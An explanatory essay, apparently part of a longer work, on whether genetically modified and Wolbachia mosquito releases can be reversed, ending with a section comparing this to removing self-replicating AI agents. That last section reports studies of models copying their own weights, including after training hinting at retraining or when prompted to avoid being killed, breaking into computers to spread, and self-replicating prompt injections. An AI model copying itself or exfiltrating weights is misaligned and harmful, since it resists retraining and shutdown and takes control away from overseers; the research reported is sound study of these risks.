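Spinner and colleagues tested this in three cages that each began with 200 larvae, half of them carriers. The gene's frequency fell by an average of 54% per generation, and the gene disappeared after an average of 7.3 generations and at most nine. This is close to simple halving, which would reduce the roughly 100 initial copies in each cage to less than one after seven generations.

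The slower decline has practical advantages. The sons of released males survive and father daughters that die before adulthood, so one release suppresses the population for several generations. Staff also no longer have to separate the sexes, because only males reach adulthood when the eggs hatch without the antibiotic. Oxitec can make the eggs in one factory and ship them to release sites. But the surviving sons also keep the gene in the population for longer after a recall.

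OX5034's limit seems to be tighter than OX513A's, at least in water without antibiotics. During a field trial in Indaiatuba, Brazil, the team hatched 12,902 fluorescent larvae from trapped eggs and raised them in such water. The 4,193 that became adults were all male. If about half of the larvae were female, none of roughly 6,450 females survived to adulthood, which suggests that fewer than one in 2,000 females with the gene would survive under those conditions.

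### Tetracycline in the environment

People and farm animals excrete tetracyclines, the antidote that keeps factory insects alive. Larvae in contaminated water might take in enough to survive, so laboratory survival figures could be too low for the wild. Curtis, Matzen and colleagues (2015), most of whom worked for Oxitec, investigated this for OX513A in *Assessment of the Impact of Potential Tetracycline Exposure on the Phenotype*. They raised carriers in different doses of four antibiotics and compared the results with concentrations that other researchers had reported from around the world, mainly in sewage and the rivers it enters. All the figures below are in nanograms per millilitre.

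| Antibiotic | Highest dose with no extra survival | Dose with half the maximum effect | Highest reported in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxytetracycline | 10 | 113 | 1.34 |
| Tetracycline | 3 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Chlortetracycline | 1 | 13 | 0.97 |
| Doxycycline | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

For the first three, even the highest concentrations reported in water should not help carriers survive, though chlortetracycline comes close. Doxycycline is the exception, because its highest reported concentration is four times the dose that had no effect and close to the dose that gave half the maximum effect.

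Curtis and colleagues reply that *Aedes aegypti* seldom breeds in sewage. It prefers fairly clean, still water, such as in discarded tyres, flower vases and storage tanks. On one day in November 2013, they sampled six containers holding larvae in Campinas, Brazil, along with creeks that receive sewage, a fish-farming lake, a stream near a poultry farm, rainwater and tap water. They detected no tetracycline, oxytetracycline or chlortetracycline in any sample, using tests that could detect amounts at least a thousand times smaller than those that help carriers survive.

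This is good evidence about those three antibiotics in ordinary containers, but the team did not test the samples for doxycycline, the antibiotic that matters most. Researchers have also found the species breeding in septic tanks, usually cracked or broken ones. Curtis and colleagues regard these as a small minority of breeding sites, and add that the larvae live in the clear water at the top while tetracyclines tend to bind to the sediment at the bottom. That is plausible, but they did not sample a septic tank to check.

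Blood is another possible source, because a female that bites someone taking antibiotics might pass enough of the drug into her eggs to protect her young. Curtis and colleagues fed adults blood and sugar water with up to 100 micrograms of chlortetracycline per millilitre, about ten times the peak level in a treated patient's blood. The adults' young survived no better than others. This result largely rules out this route for chlortetracycline, but it is less conclusive for doxycycline, which has the same effect on larvae at about a twenty-seventh of the dose.

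The factory's waste water may be a more obvious risk than flower vases. Staff add 30 micrograms of chlortetracycline per millilitre at the start of rearing, and Curtis and colleagues still found 1.4 micrograms per millilitre at the end. Survival reaches its maximum at about 1 microgram per millilitre, so larvae that escaped in undiluted waste water could grow up, although dilution would soon remove the protection.

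More survivors would slow the gene's disappearance but probably not prevent it. If a tenth of all larvae grew up in water with enough antibiotic to protect them completely, and the rest in clean water, average relative survival would rise from 0.04 to about 0.14. The gene would still lose most of its share in each generation. If half of the larvae grew up in such water, the gene would decline about as fast as OX5034 does. It would persist across a whole city only if nearly every breeding site were contaminated. A single septic tank whose mosquitoes kept laying eggs in the same water could in principle preserve the gene for much longer, and a survey of flower vases and tyres would miss it.

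### How well the releases suppressed mosquitoes

The first trial to suppress a wild population took place on Grand Cayman in 2010. Harris, McKemey, Nimmo and several colleagues, some of them Oxitec employees, reported it in *Successful suppression of a field mosquito population by sustained release* (2012). By the end, the 16-hectare release area had 80% fewer mosquitoes than nearby areas without releases, according to Imperial College London's *80% suppression of a field mosquito population using engineered male mosquitoes*. In *GM trials slash dengue mosquito numbers*, the campaign group GeneWatch objects that the team had to release far more males than it had expected.

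The trial in Itaberaba, a suburb of Juazeiro, shows why releases have to be so large. Carvalho et al. began in May 2011 with a six-week test, releasing 2,800 males per hectare each week. They estimated that released males outnumbered wild ones by 3.7 to 1, yet released males had fathered only 10.2% of the 9,252 larvae hatched from eggs collected in traps. On average, a released male was therefore about 3% as successful at mating as a wild male. The true figure may be slightly higher, because some of the wild females had mated elsewhere before they arrived.

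The team wanted released males to father half of all larvae and calculated that this would take about 25,000 males per hectare per week. Even after greatly increasing production, the factory could not supply enough males for the original 11 hectares, so the team halved the area in February 2012. In the six weeks around the turn of the year, an average of about 28,600 males per hectare per week had fathered 43% of larvae.

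The estimated number of wild adults fell from 418 per hectare before January to 20 per hectare from May 2012, which is the 95% reduction mentioned earlier. One likely reason the egg traps showed a smaller fall is that the measure was the share of traps with any eggs, and a single female is enough to make a trap count.

Neither of these sites was isolated, so wild mosquitoes could fly in throughout the trials. *Elimination of a closed population of the yellow fever mosquito, Aedes aegypti* (Patil, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes releases of OX513A in an outdoor containment facility in India, which kept wild mosquitoes out. The releases eliminated the population. This supports the view that immigration limited the results in the open trials, although eliminating a population is much easier in a closed facility than in a city.

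The effect of suppression on disease is less certain. Science News' *GM mosquitoes succeed at reducing dengue, company says* reports that dengue cases fell by 91%, from 133 to 12, in the parts of Piracicaba, Brazil, where Oxitec released males, and by 52% in much of the rest of the city. The figures come from a company press statement and cover one year in which dengue was declining anyway.

The Indaiatuba trial of OX5034 ran from May 2018 to April 2019 in four neighbourhoods, each with a treated area of about one hectare. A fifth neighbourhood served as a control. Two areas received 100 males per resident per week and the other two received 500. Suppression peaked at 88% to 96% over a four-week period, depending on the area. Averaged over the whole high season, it was 72% and 81% in the lower-dose areas and 78% and 81% in the higher-dose areas. Releasing five times as many males made little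 difference, and Spinner and colleagues think even lower doses might have worked.

Brazil's biosafety commission completed its risk assessment of OX513A in April 2014. According to *Use of transgenic Aedes aegypti in Brazil* (Paes de Andrade, Aragão and colleagues, 2016), this made Brazil the first country to approve a genetically modified mosquito for unrestricted release. Oxitec has since moved to another strain, OX5034. By October 2022 the commission had approved OX5034 for commercial release anywhere in Brazil, and Oxitec was already supplying it there in boxes of eggs that need only water. By then, the US Environmental Protection Agency had also approved pilot projects in Florida and Texas.

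### What happens when releases stop

When a RIDL programme stops, the gene should disappear and the wild mosquitoes should return, because females once again mate mainly with wild males. The return of the wild mosquitoes is the drawback of being able to recall the release. Unlike a city with established *Wolbachia*, a city that uses RIDL has to keep buying males for as long as it wants fewer mosquitoes.

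The early trials provide little evidence about either effect. In Itaberaba, Carvalho et al. continued releases at about a tenth of the earlier rate after the population had fallen, to stop it from recovering. They also started releases in a strip next to the treated area to reduce the number of wild mosquitoes coming in. Luiza Garziera and colleagues point out in *Effect of interruption of over-flooding releases of transgenic mosquitoes over wild population* (2017) that earlier studies had not shown what happens when releases end.

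A Puerto Rico trial of the male-only *Wolbachia* method, which is also self-limiting, gives an idea of how quickly mosquitoes can return. *Incompatible Aedes aegypti male releases as an intervention to reduce mosquito population* reports that the number of females fell to about half the number in the control areas, then returned to the control level about two months after releases stopped. Recovery from a 95% reduction might take longer, unless mosquitoes flew in from neighbouring areas.

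The best evidence on the gene itself comes from Indaiatuba, where Spinner and colleagues monitored the sites for 48 weeks after the last release. They found no fluorescent larvae from week 13 onwards in three of the four areas, and none from week 24 in the fourth, which had received the higher dose and a surrounding buffer zone of extra releases.

Week 13 is earlier than halving alone would predict, because thirteen weeks is only about three mosquito generations and three halvings would leave an eighth of the original carrier share. The areas were so small that wild mosquitoes from outside probably diluted the gene quickly, and egg traps can miss a rare gene. The gene persisted longer in the area with a buffer zone, which fits this explanation, although one area is weak evidence. A programme covering a whole city would have less immigration, so the gene might take closer to the seven to nine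 generations it took to disappear in cages.

The largest OX513A releases took place in Jacobina, a city of about 75,000 people in the Brazilian state of Bahia. *Transgenic Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Transfer Genes into a Natural Population* (Evans, Kotsakiozi and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff released about 450,000 males a week for 27 months, from June 2013 to September 2015, or roughly 50 million in total. The releases greatly reduced the wild population at first, but it began to recover after about 18 months and returned almost to its original level while releases continued.

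Evans and colleagues mention that wild females may have begun to avoid the released males, as has happened in other programmes that release sterile males. This would harm mosquito control and could stop a release from working before anyone decides to end it. It would also make a recall easier, because fewer matings with released males produce fewer carriers.

### The dispute over Jacobina

Evans and colleagues tested whether DNA from the released insects had entered the local population. Jacobina suited the test because the city is surrounded by several kilometres of dry scrub where *Aedes aegypti* cannot breed, so few mosquitoes arrive from elsewhere. The team compared the release strain with local mosquitoes collected before the releases, using more than 21,000 points in the genome where individuals differ. They then took larvae from egg traps 6, 12 and 27–30 months after releases began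 and estimated how much of each larva's DNA came from the release strain.

They tested about 340 larvae in this way, all without the fluorescent marker. Those larvae should not have had the lethal gene either, because the two genes are inserted together. Before the releases, no local mosquito had scored above 2%. In Centro, a neighbourhood about four kilometres from the release areas, the highest score afterwards was 4%. Evans and colleagues used both figures as cutoffs. Pooling their results for the three neighbourhoods with releases gives:

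| Time since releases began | Larvae tested | Scored above 2% | Scored above 4% | Average share of DNA from release strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 99 | 29% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 12 months | 135 | 51% | 22% | 3.0% |
| 27–30 months | 69 | 22% | 13% | 1.7% |

Evans and colleagues conclude that about 10% to 60% of mosquitoes had some DNA from the release strain, depending on the sample and the cutoff. On average, the larvae in the table got only 2–3% of their DNA from the released insects, and none had the marker, so the 10–60% range should not be read as the share of mosquitoes that were genetically modified.

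Leakage and ordinary inheritance are enough to explain this. Suppose released males father 1,000 larvae and about 40 survive. Each survivor has one copy of the lethal gene, and half of its DNA comes from the release strain. When these survivors mate with local mosquitoes, half of their young inherit the gene, and nearly all of those die. The other half do not inherit it, so they survive as well as local larvae, and about a quarter of their DNA comes from the release strain.

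From then on, the lethal gene no longer affects what happens to that DNA. If these mosquitoes mate with locals, the share in each of their young is about an eighth, but about twice as many mosquitoes now have some, so the total amount in the population stays roughly constant unless natural selection or immigration reduces it. By contrast, the lethal gene's share falls to about 4% of its previous level each generation. DNA close to the lethal gene on the same chromosome mostly disappears with it, because the two are usually inherited together.

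The known leakage was also large enough to produce the amounts in the table. Suppose that released males fathered 43% of larvae, as they did in Itaberaba. About 3% of the next adults would then be surviving offspring of released males. In the following generation, about 3% of larvae without the gene would have one of these survivors as a parent and would get a quarter of their DNA from the release strain. This would raise the average share of release-strain DNA by about 0.7 percentage points per generation, or 3 to 4 points over five generations. Evans and colleagues found 2.2% at six months. The same calculation gives about 7% after ten generations, but they found 3.0% at twelve months, so either the survivors bred less well than local mosquitoes or released males mated less often in Jacobina than in Itaberaba.

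In March 2020 Scientific Reports, the journal that had published the paper, issued a formal warning to readers, an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2020). The editors did not say who had raised the concerns, so the notice does not make clear to what extent they came from Oxitec. Expert reviewers the journal consulted agreed that the scientific concerns were valid.

The most important concern was that Evans and colleagues took no samples more than a few weeks after the releases ended, so they had no evidence on whether the DNA remained. The title also did not make clear that they had sampled during the release period and tested only insects without the inserted genes. The paper did not mention that some of the same people had previously found that the inserted gene disappears from the population over time.

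The editors also objected to a claim that the mixed population was probably "more robust" than the original one. The release strain has Cuban and Mexican ancestry, and Evans and colleagues reasoned that crosses between such different populations tend to be vigorous. The editors said that the paper had no data to support this, and that its own results showed a decline in mosquitoes with mixed ancestry. They also thought that a closing remark about the importance of genetic monitoring could wrongly suggest that nobody was monitoring the releases, when Brazil's biosafety commission was.

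Some of the ten authors told the journal that they had not approved the final version. The editors offered them the chance to publish a correction, but they did not agree on one that fully dealt with the problems. Six authors agreed with the expression of concern, and the other four, including Evans and the senior author, Jeffrey Powell, disagreed.

The editors did not dispute the central finding that larvae without the lethal gene had DNA from the release strain. Gene Drive Network notes that almost any genetic control method will have this effect unless the released insects cannot produce fertile young with local ones. The speculation about more robust mosquitoes deserves little weight. It is unclear whether the DNA persisted. Its decline between 12 and 27 months could mean that natural selection was removing it, but could also be chance, since the last sample included only 69 larvae from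 the release areas.

There is also little evidence that the DNA does harm. Evans and colleagues infected females of the release strain and of the original Jacobina population with one strain each of dengue and Zika virus, and found no significant difference in how much virus the two groups carried. They worried that released insects might introduce genes for insecticide resistance, but Carvalho et al. report that OX513A is susceptible to the common insecticides in tests, so its DNA should, if anything, make local mosquitoes easier to kill.

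Spinner and colleagues present this as an advantage of OX5034. The surviving sons pass insecticide-susceptible DNA to a population that may have become resistant, and the team expects this to reduce resistance while the lethal gene disappears. Oxitec's staff describe the strain as self-limiting but also hope that some of its DNA will remain, which is consistent only if "self-limiting" refers to the inserted genes alone. A health department that stopped releases could expect those genes to disappear within months, or perhaps a year with OX5034, but it could not expect every descendant of the released mosquitoes to disappear.

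## Estimating what removal would take

A city that stops releasing RIDL males can wait for the lethal gene to disappear, but someone would have to remove an established *Wolbachia* infection. No health department appears to have done so deliberately in the field. Singapore came closest when it tried to suppress an infection that its own programme had started by accident. Most programmes have had no reason to try, because the infection reduces dengue, so the lack of successful removals is only weak evidence that removal is impossible.

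A programme could remove an infection by releasing uninfected mosquitoes until the infected share fell below the invasion threshold. It could also replace the strain with another, or kill the whole local mosquito population.

### Diluting the infection

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, the low end of the plausible range for wMel near Cairns. In a suburb with 1,000 uninfected mosquitoes, adding 250 carriers brings the infected share to 250 out of 1,250, or 0.2. Establishing the infection therefore takes just over 0.25 released mosquitoes per resident mosquito.

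Now suppose 95% of the mosquitoes are infected, close to the long-term average of 94% that Hoffmann and colleagues measured at Yorkeys Knob. For the 950 carriers in every 1,000 mosquitoes to make up less than a fifth of the population, the total must exceed 4,750, so the programme must add more than 3,750 uninfected mosquitoes. That is 3.75 per resident mosquito, or 15 times as many as it took to establish the infection.

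The ratio depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is p̂, establishing Wolbachia requires releasing p̂ / (1 − p̂) carriers per resident mosquito, and removing it once 95% of mosquitoes carry it requires releasing 0.95 / p̂ − 1 uninfected mosquitoes per resident.

| Threshold | Carriers to establish, per resident mosquito | Uninfected mosquitoes to remove, per resident mosquito | Removal compared with establishment |
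|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 15 times as many |
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 1.71 | About 3 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Slightly fewer |

So a strain that is easy to establish is hard to remove. These figures are minimums because they assume that the programme releases all the mosquitoes, of both sexes, in one pulse, that the released mosquitoes survive and mate as well as the residents, and that no mosquitoes fly in from elsewhere.

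Real programmes release far more than the minimum. *Modeling confinement and reversibility of threshold-dependent gene drive systems* (Sánchez, Bennett and colleagues, 2020) simulated mosquito releases in Yorkeys Knob and checked its model against the 2011 *Wolbachia* data. Its modelled schedule for the 2011 release totals about 60 mosquitoes per household over ten weeks, in a suburb with about 15 adult mosquitoes per household. That is four released for each resident mosquito, or 16 times the minimum for a threshold of 0.2. Some of this excess replaced mosquitoes that died between weekly releases, and the programme may have released more than it needed. But if removal required a similar excess, it would take about 60 uninfected mosquitoes for each resident one.

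A release that barely met the target would also work very slowly. In the threshold model with a 20% fitness cost, an infected share of 19% would still be about 15% after ten generations, or roughly a year. Releasing 8.5 uninfected mosquitoes per resident mosquito would initially cut the share to 10%, and it would then fall to about 2% over the same period.

The main drawback of dilution is that half of the released mosquitoes are females, which bite. Yorkeys Knob has 923 households and therefore about 14,000 adult mosquitoes. The smallest release that could remove *Wolbachia* would be about 52,000 mosquitoes, including 26,000 females, or 28 females per household. These females would be good at transmitting dengue because they would not carry *Wolbachia*. A health department would find this hard to justify unless the *Wolbachia* infection had turned out to be dangerous.

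Releasing only uninfected males would avoid the extra bites, but it would take much longer. An infected female passes on the bacterium whichever male she mates with, so the extra males help only the 5% of females that are uninfected. Even if nearly every male were uninfected, infected females would leave 80% as many offspring as uninfected ones. The ratio of uninfected to infected females would then rise by a quarter in each generation, and uninfected females would need about 20 generations to go from 5% to 80%. The programme would have to release very large numbers of males in the suburb for two years, and it would not work at all if no uninfected females were left at the start.

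### Return from untreated areas

The calculation also treats the suburb as one well-mixed population. Most *Aedes aegypti* stay near the house where they emerged, so a programme has to get below the threshold almost everywhere, not just on average.

Sánchez and colleagues simulated removing UDMEL, an engineered genetic system with a threshold of about 24%, similar to that of *Wolbachia*. They did not simulate removing *Wolbachia* itself. Females that carry UDMEL put toxins in their eggs, and only offspring that inherit the antidotes survive. In the simulation, a single release of 20 males at each of half the households was enough to establish UDMEL throughout Yorkeys Knob.

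Removing UDMEL required releasing females as well as males. When the simulated programme released ten of each at three-quarters of the households, even 20 weekly releases failed. Sánchez and colleagues found that UDMEL stayed above its threshold in a few households and slowly recolonised the suburb from there. A few unsearched computers could undo a clean-up of AI agents in the same way. Removal succeeded only when the programme treated every household for at least 15 weeks. In a version of the model where all the mosquitoes mixed freely, 16 weekly releases at a quarter of the households were enough.

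Sánchez and colleagues had better results with translocations, in which two chromosomes have swapped segments. Translocations have a threshold of about 50% if they carry no fitness cost, so establishing them and removing them each take seven weekly releases of only males at half the households. They therefore recommend translocations for field trials that may have to be reversed. *Wolbachia* programmes, by contrast, have reason to prefer a low threshold, because it lets them release fewer mosquitoes.

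Untreated suburbs cause the same problem on a larger scale. If a programme cleared one suburb of Cairns, carriers would fly in from surrounding suburbs, and an inflow above Turelli and Barton's limit of 1% per generation would eventually bring the infection back. The infection would also spread inward from the edges. At the 110 to 186 metres a year that Schmidt and colleagues measured in the city, it would refill a cleared circle of 500-metre radius in roughly three to five years.

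A programme would therefore have to treat the whole connected area at about the same time, or treat the area up to a barrier such as a highway and keep defending that barrier. Removal would be much easier from a small patch surrounded by uninfected mosquitoes, for the same reason that small releases tend to fail.

### How a male-only release can establish itself

Male-only *Wolbachia* releases should never require a removal effort, because males cannot pass on the bacterium and half of those released die within about four days. However, when the factory sorts males from females, a few infected females usually get through, and they can pass it on.

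Brelsfoard, St Clair and Dobson (2009), in *Integration of irradiation with cytoplasmic incompatibility*, warned that accidentally releasing females into a shrinking population could replace it with an infected one instead of eliminating it. The releases themselves make this more likely. If nine in ten males in an area are released infected males, an uninfected female has a one in ten chance of mating with a compatible male, while an infected female is compatible with all of them. Even with a 20% fitness cost, the infected female leaves eight times as many offspring on average. Infected females have this advantage even when they are very rare, because the releases have already made infected males common.

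Once releases stop, the usual threshold applies again, and the line left by a few infected females among many wild ones will probably die out. The infection is most likely to become established when releases have nearly eliminated the wild mosquitoes. Passing a threshold of 0.2 takes more than 250 carriers if 1,000 wild mosquitoes remain, but only three if eight remain.

Infected females released by accident do not always establish Wolbachia in the wild population. *A standalone incompatible insect technique enables mosquito suppression in the urban subtropics* describes a trial in which females made up about 0.13% of the mosquitoes prepared for release, and staff did not sterilise them. Of the females trapped at the release site, 17 of 1,713 were infected in the first phase and 14 of 2,521 in the second. In the second phase, 378 egg traps contained larvae, and only two of those had infected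 larvae. The trial suppressed the wild population without replacing it with an infected one.

Singapore's programme uses the Wolbachia strain wAlbB. In its first small releases, about one mosquito in 1,000 was female. Infected larvae appeared in egg traps towards the end of these releases and for up to 11 weeks afterwards. The wild population then recovered, and staff caught no infected females in the last 38 weeks of monitoring.

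In the next phase, the programme tried a different safeguard at each of its two sites. In Yishun, staff gave the sorted mosquitoes a low dose of X-rays, which sterilises females but leaves males able to compete for mates. Between 0.1% and 0.3% of the released mosquitoes were still female, but the infection did not establish itself in more than two years. In Tampines, staff relied on an automated sorting system with an estimated error rate of one female per billion males. The releases reduced the number of wild females by about 98%. After a year with very few wild mosquitoes, the number of infected females in the traps rose steadily from May 2020.

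The Singapore team thinks that as few as three fertile females may have been enough. At an error rate of one in a billion, the trial would have had to release about three billion males to let three females through, far more than it can have released. Either the sorting was much less accurate in practice, or the females came from somewhere else. The team thinks they are unlikely to have descended from the first releases, because 38 weeks passed without a catch.

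The programme has since used irradiation in a larger randomised trial (Lim, Chong and colleagues, 2026). Eight areas of the city received irradiated males for up to two years and seven received none. After at least six months of releases, 6% of residents tested for suspected dengue in the treated areas had it, compared with 21% in the others. The protective efficacy was 71–72% after three months or more, so sterilising stray females did not stop the releases from working. Irradiation takes much less effort than removing an established infection, but a programme has to adopt it before anything goes wrong.

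### Replacing the strain or killing the population

Replacement relies on strains that are incompatible with each other. *The Wolbachia strain wAu provides highly efficient virus transmission blocking* reports that none of 667 eggs hatched when wMel males mated with wAlbB females, and none of 821 hatched in the reverse cross. In a mixed population, females with the rarer strain lose more eggs, so the more common strain tends to replace the other. If the two strains harm their hosts equally, the threshold is one half, and a programme would have to release slightly more than one new carrier per resident mosquito. That is far fewer than dilution requires, but it leaves the city's mosquitoes permanently infected with a different strain. Nguyen and colleagues' switch from wMelPop to wMel did not test this in the field, because wMelPop had already declined by itself.

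Releasing only males with the second strain could avoid a new infection if they were perfectly sorted from the females. Soh, Ho and colleagues simulated this for a population where wAlbB had accidentally established itself (*Strategies to Mitigate Establishment under the Wolbachia Incompatible Insect Technique*, 2022). Releasing 60,000 wMel males a week eliminated wAlbB. With no stray females, 40,000 a week were too few, and wAlbB recovered when the releases ended.

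In the model, wMel took over if any of the released mosquitoes were female, even at an error rate of one in a billion. The one-in-a-billion result is hard to believe, because releasing a billion males at 60,000 a week would take more than 300 years. A tiny fraction of a mosquito can presumably found a population in the model. The same result is much more plausible at an error rate of one in 1,000, because that rate would release 60 females a week.

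The remaining option is to wipe out the whole local population, including uninfected mosquitoes. Fertile males with the same strain cannot do this, because they produce viable offspring with infected females. In Soh and colleagues' simulations, sterilising only the stray females therefore left the established infection in place, but sterilising the males as well eliminated it. The model assumes that irradiated males are completely sterile and that no mosquitoes arrive from outside.

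Singapore tried this in Tampines. The programme first paused releases in the core of the site, then released sterile males in selected apartment blocks, but the number of infected females kept rising. From July 2020 it released sterile males throughout the core. The X-ray dose needed to sterilise about 94% of these males also made them less fit. Infected and wild females both fell below 0.1 per trap, a level associated with a low risk of dengue, although they rebounded temporarily in November. The programme had suppressed the infection but had not shown that it could eradicate it. It also had little reason to pursue eradication, since dengue incidence in the area that year was about half that in the control sites.

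RIDL males might work too. They carry no *Wolbachia*, so infected females could mate with them successfully, and the lethal gene would kill most of the offspring. This inference from how the two methods work would need a field test.

Local elimination is possible in some places. *Alternative strategies for mosquito-borne arbovirus control* mentions that incompatible males eradicated a different mosquito, *Culex pipiens fatigans*, from a village in Myanmar decades ago. In a city, mosquitoes from outside would eventually recolonize the area, bringing the infection back if they carried it.

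Insecticide may sometimes remove much of a Wolbachia infection unintentionally. At one site with both infected and uninfected mosquitoes, the population crashed after treatment with spinosad, which kills larvae. The uninfected mosquitoes soon recovered to higher numbers than before, but those with wMel did not, probably because infected eggs survive less well, leaving no reserve of dormant eggs to replace the lost adults. Insecticide might be a cheaper way to reverse an infection than releasing mosquitoes, but only if enough uninfected eggs remain, which would be less likely in a suburb where 95% of mosquitoes are infected.

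### Reversing a gene drive

Researchers have studied reversal in more detail for gene drives, though only in models and caged populations. The most common design carries a guide and the gene for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA. The guide directs Cas9 to the matching place on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so nearly all of the insect's offspring inherit it.

Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017) modelled three countermeasures to a gene drive in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives*. A resistant gene has a changed sequence that the drive cannot cut. A reversal drive uses the original drive's Cas9 to cut out and replace that drive. An immunising reversal drive carries its own Cas9 and replaces both the original drive and the ordinary gene.

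In their main simulations, the countermeasure, either a resistant gene or a reversal drive, arrives after eight generations, when the original drive has passed 20%. Neither reliably eliminates the original drive, and the drive, the countermeasure and the ordinary gene can all persist together indefinitely. With a reversal drive, they coexist because each has an advantage over one of the others. The original drive converts the ordinary gene, the reversal drive converts the original drive, and the ordinary gene, which carries no fitness cost, gains on the reversal drive.

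A larger release can be less effective. In a model by Vella and colleagues, adding one reversal-drive insect for every resident left the original drive at roughly the same frequency. When they added one for every ten residents, the original drive first increased and then fell almost to zero. In a real population, chance could eliminate it at that point, but the model does not include chance, population size or geography. A very large release would probably also work, but it would require rearing several insects for each one in the wild.

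The immunising reversal drive eliminates the original drive whatever the size of the release, but it also eliminates the ordinary gene and leaves Cas9 in the population. The reversal drive may eventually disappear if resistant genes arise naturally. *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives* notes that researchers have not yet tested this type of drive extensively in the laboratory.

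Cage experiments also support the prediction that a drive and its countermeasure can coexist. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* describes an experiment with mosquitoes that make a Cas9-blocking protein. Caged populations with only the drive collapsed after six generations. Those that also received the blocking gene survived, but the drive remained in them, at an equilibrium with the blocking gene.

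*Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* describes a later test in large cages, in which researchers inhibited the drive by repeatedly adding mosquitoes with the blocking gene. But the team's initial model had underestimated how well the drive would perform and overestimated the fitness of the blocking mosquitoes. A programme that used such a model to plan a recall could have released too few blocking mosquitoes.

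## Identifying what an AI agent copies and what it needs

Singapore's programme could identify the mosquitoes it wanted to remove by testing them for *Wolbachia*. Anyone trying to remove a population of AI agents must first decide what to search for. A copy might be a file of more than a hundred gigabytes, a few pages of text, or a character that people recreate by pasting text into their own chatbots. Each kind needs different resources to keep running, and different people control those resources.

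### Weights, agent files and personas

A model that copies its own weights has to move a very large file to another computer, along with the software that runs the model and the harness that lets it act. The computer needs enough disk space for the file and, for most capable models, a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that can do many of the model's calculations at once. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, 2026) points out that the copy depends on no outside service once the transfer is complete. It still needs the computer, electricity and a network connection. The computer's owner controls all three, but has to know about the copy to act against it. A copy that rents its computer also needs money and an account with a hosting company.

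An agent that copies only its files needs less hardware but depends more on other people and companies. In an example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server through her hosting account, installs the free agent software, adds its own text files and starts the new agent. Alice pays for the server. Whenever the new agent has to plan its next action, it sends a request to a company that runs a model.

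The copy therefore needs a host, a model supplier, a source of money and login details for each service. These requirements are somewhat flexible, because some hosting is free and an agent can switch to another company's model. The essay also describes experiments in which agents try to earn their own money. When it was published, many of these had failed, but some had succeeded.

The weights of the largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 2.4 million times the 50 kilobytes estimated for an agent's text files. Over a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the weights would take more than 26 hours to upload and the text files a fraction of a second.

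A persona is a character that a chatbot adopts in conversation. People spread it by sharing text that brings out the same character in other people's chatbots. The essay excludes such personas because they can't spread without human help. They need no server or money of their own, only people who want to share the text and chatbots that respond to it. A chatbot company can change how its model responds to the text, but it can't delete the copies people have saved elsewhere.

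Agents can sometimes do the copying instead of people. In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) reports that OpenAI's testing system found text that led agents in a simulation to copy it into their own emails and files. OpenAI, which disclosed the case in September 2026, saw no effect outside the simulation. Such text needs agents that read messages from others and can send their own, and the organisations running those agents control both abilities.

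| | Weights | Agent files | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What spreads** | Model file, software to run it, harness | Text files, about 50 KB | Text that brings out a character |
| **Hardware** | Usually a computer with a GPU | A small server | None of its own |
| **Model supplier** | None | Essential | The chatbot each person already uses |
| **Money** | Rent, unless it runs on a hijacked computer | Server and model fees, unless free | None |
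| **Credentials** | Access to each new computer | Accounts with the host and supplier | Each person's own account |
| **Human help** | None after launch, in tests | None in principle | At every step |
| **Who controls these** | Owner of each computer, or its host | Host, model supplier, payment services, account holder | People who share the text, chatbot companies |

### Scores for the separate steps

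Researchers have tested weight copying far more thoroughly than the other two. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tasks called RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025. They divide replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying weights out of storage, setting up the copy on another computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. They concluded that the models they tested were not a credible threat but succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly. Air and colleagues mention that one of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

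AISI found that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power but weak at setting up copies on it and keeping access to it. Those weaknesses are less reassuring for agents that copy only their files, because a small text-based agent is much easier to set up than a large model, although it would still have to stay running.

According to Air and colleagues, the capability that AISI measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. RepliBench scores each part of escaping and spreading separately, and AISI warns that a model that passed every part might still fail to put them together. The 60% is therefore not the chance that a model in 2025 would escape and spread.

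AISI also saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. Other researchers have seen attempts after giving models a reason to make them. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed." Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

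The evidence that models can replicate is much stronger than the evidence that they tend to do it unprompted. This offers limited reassurance about a recall, because a person can prompt a model to replicate, and the copies are then just as hard to remove.

### Copying a whole model to another computer

Air and colleagues tested the full sequence in May 2026. In each run, they instructed an agent on one computer to break into a second computer, copy a model onto it and start the model there. They gave the second computer a web application with a single, simple security flaw and hardware that could run the model. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The last column of the table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

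| Model directing the agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
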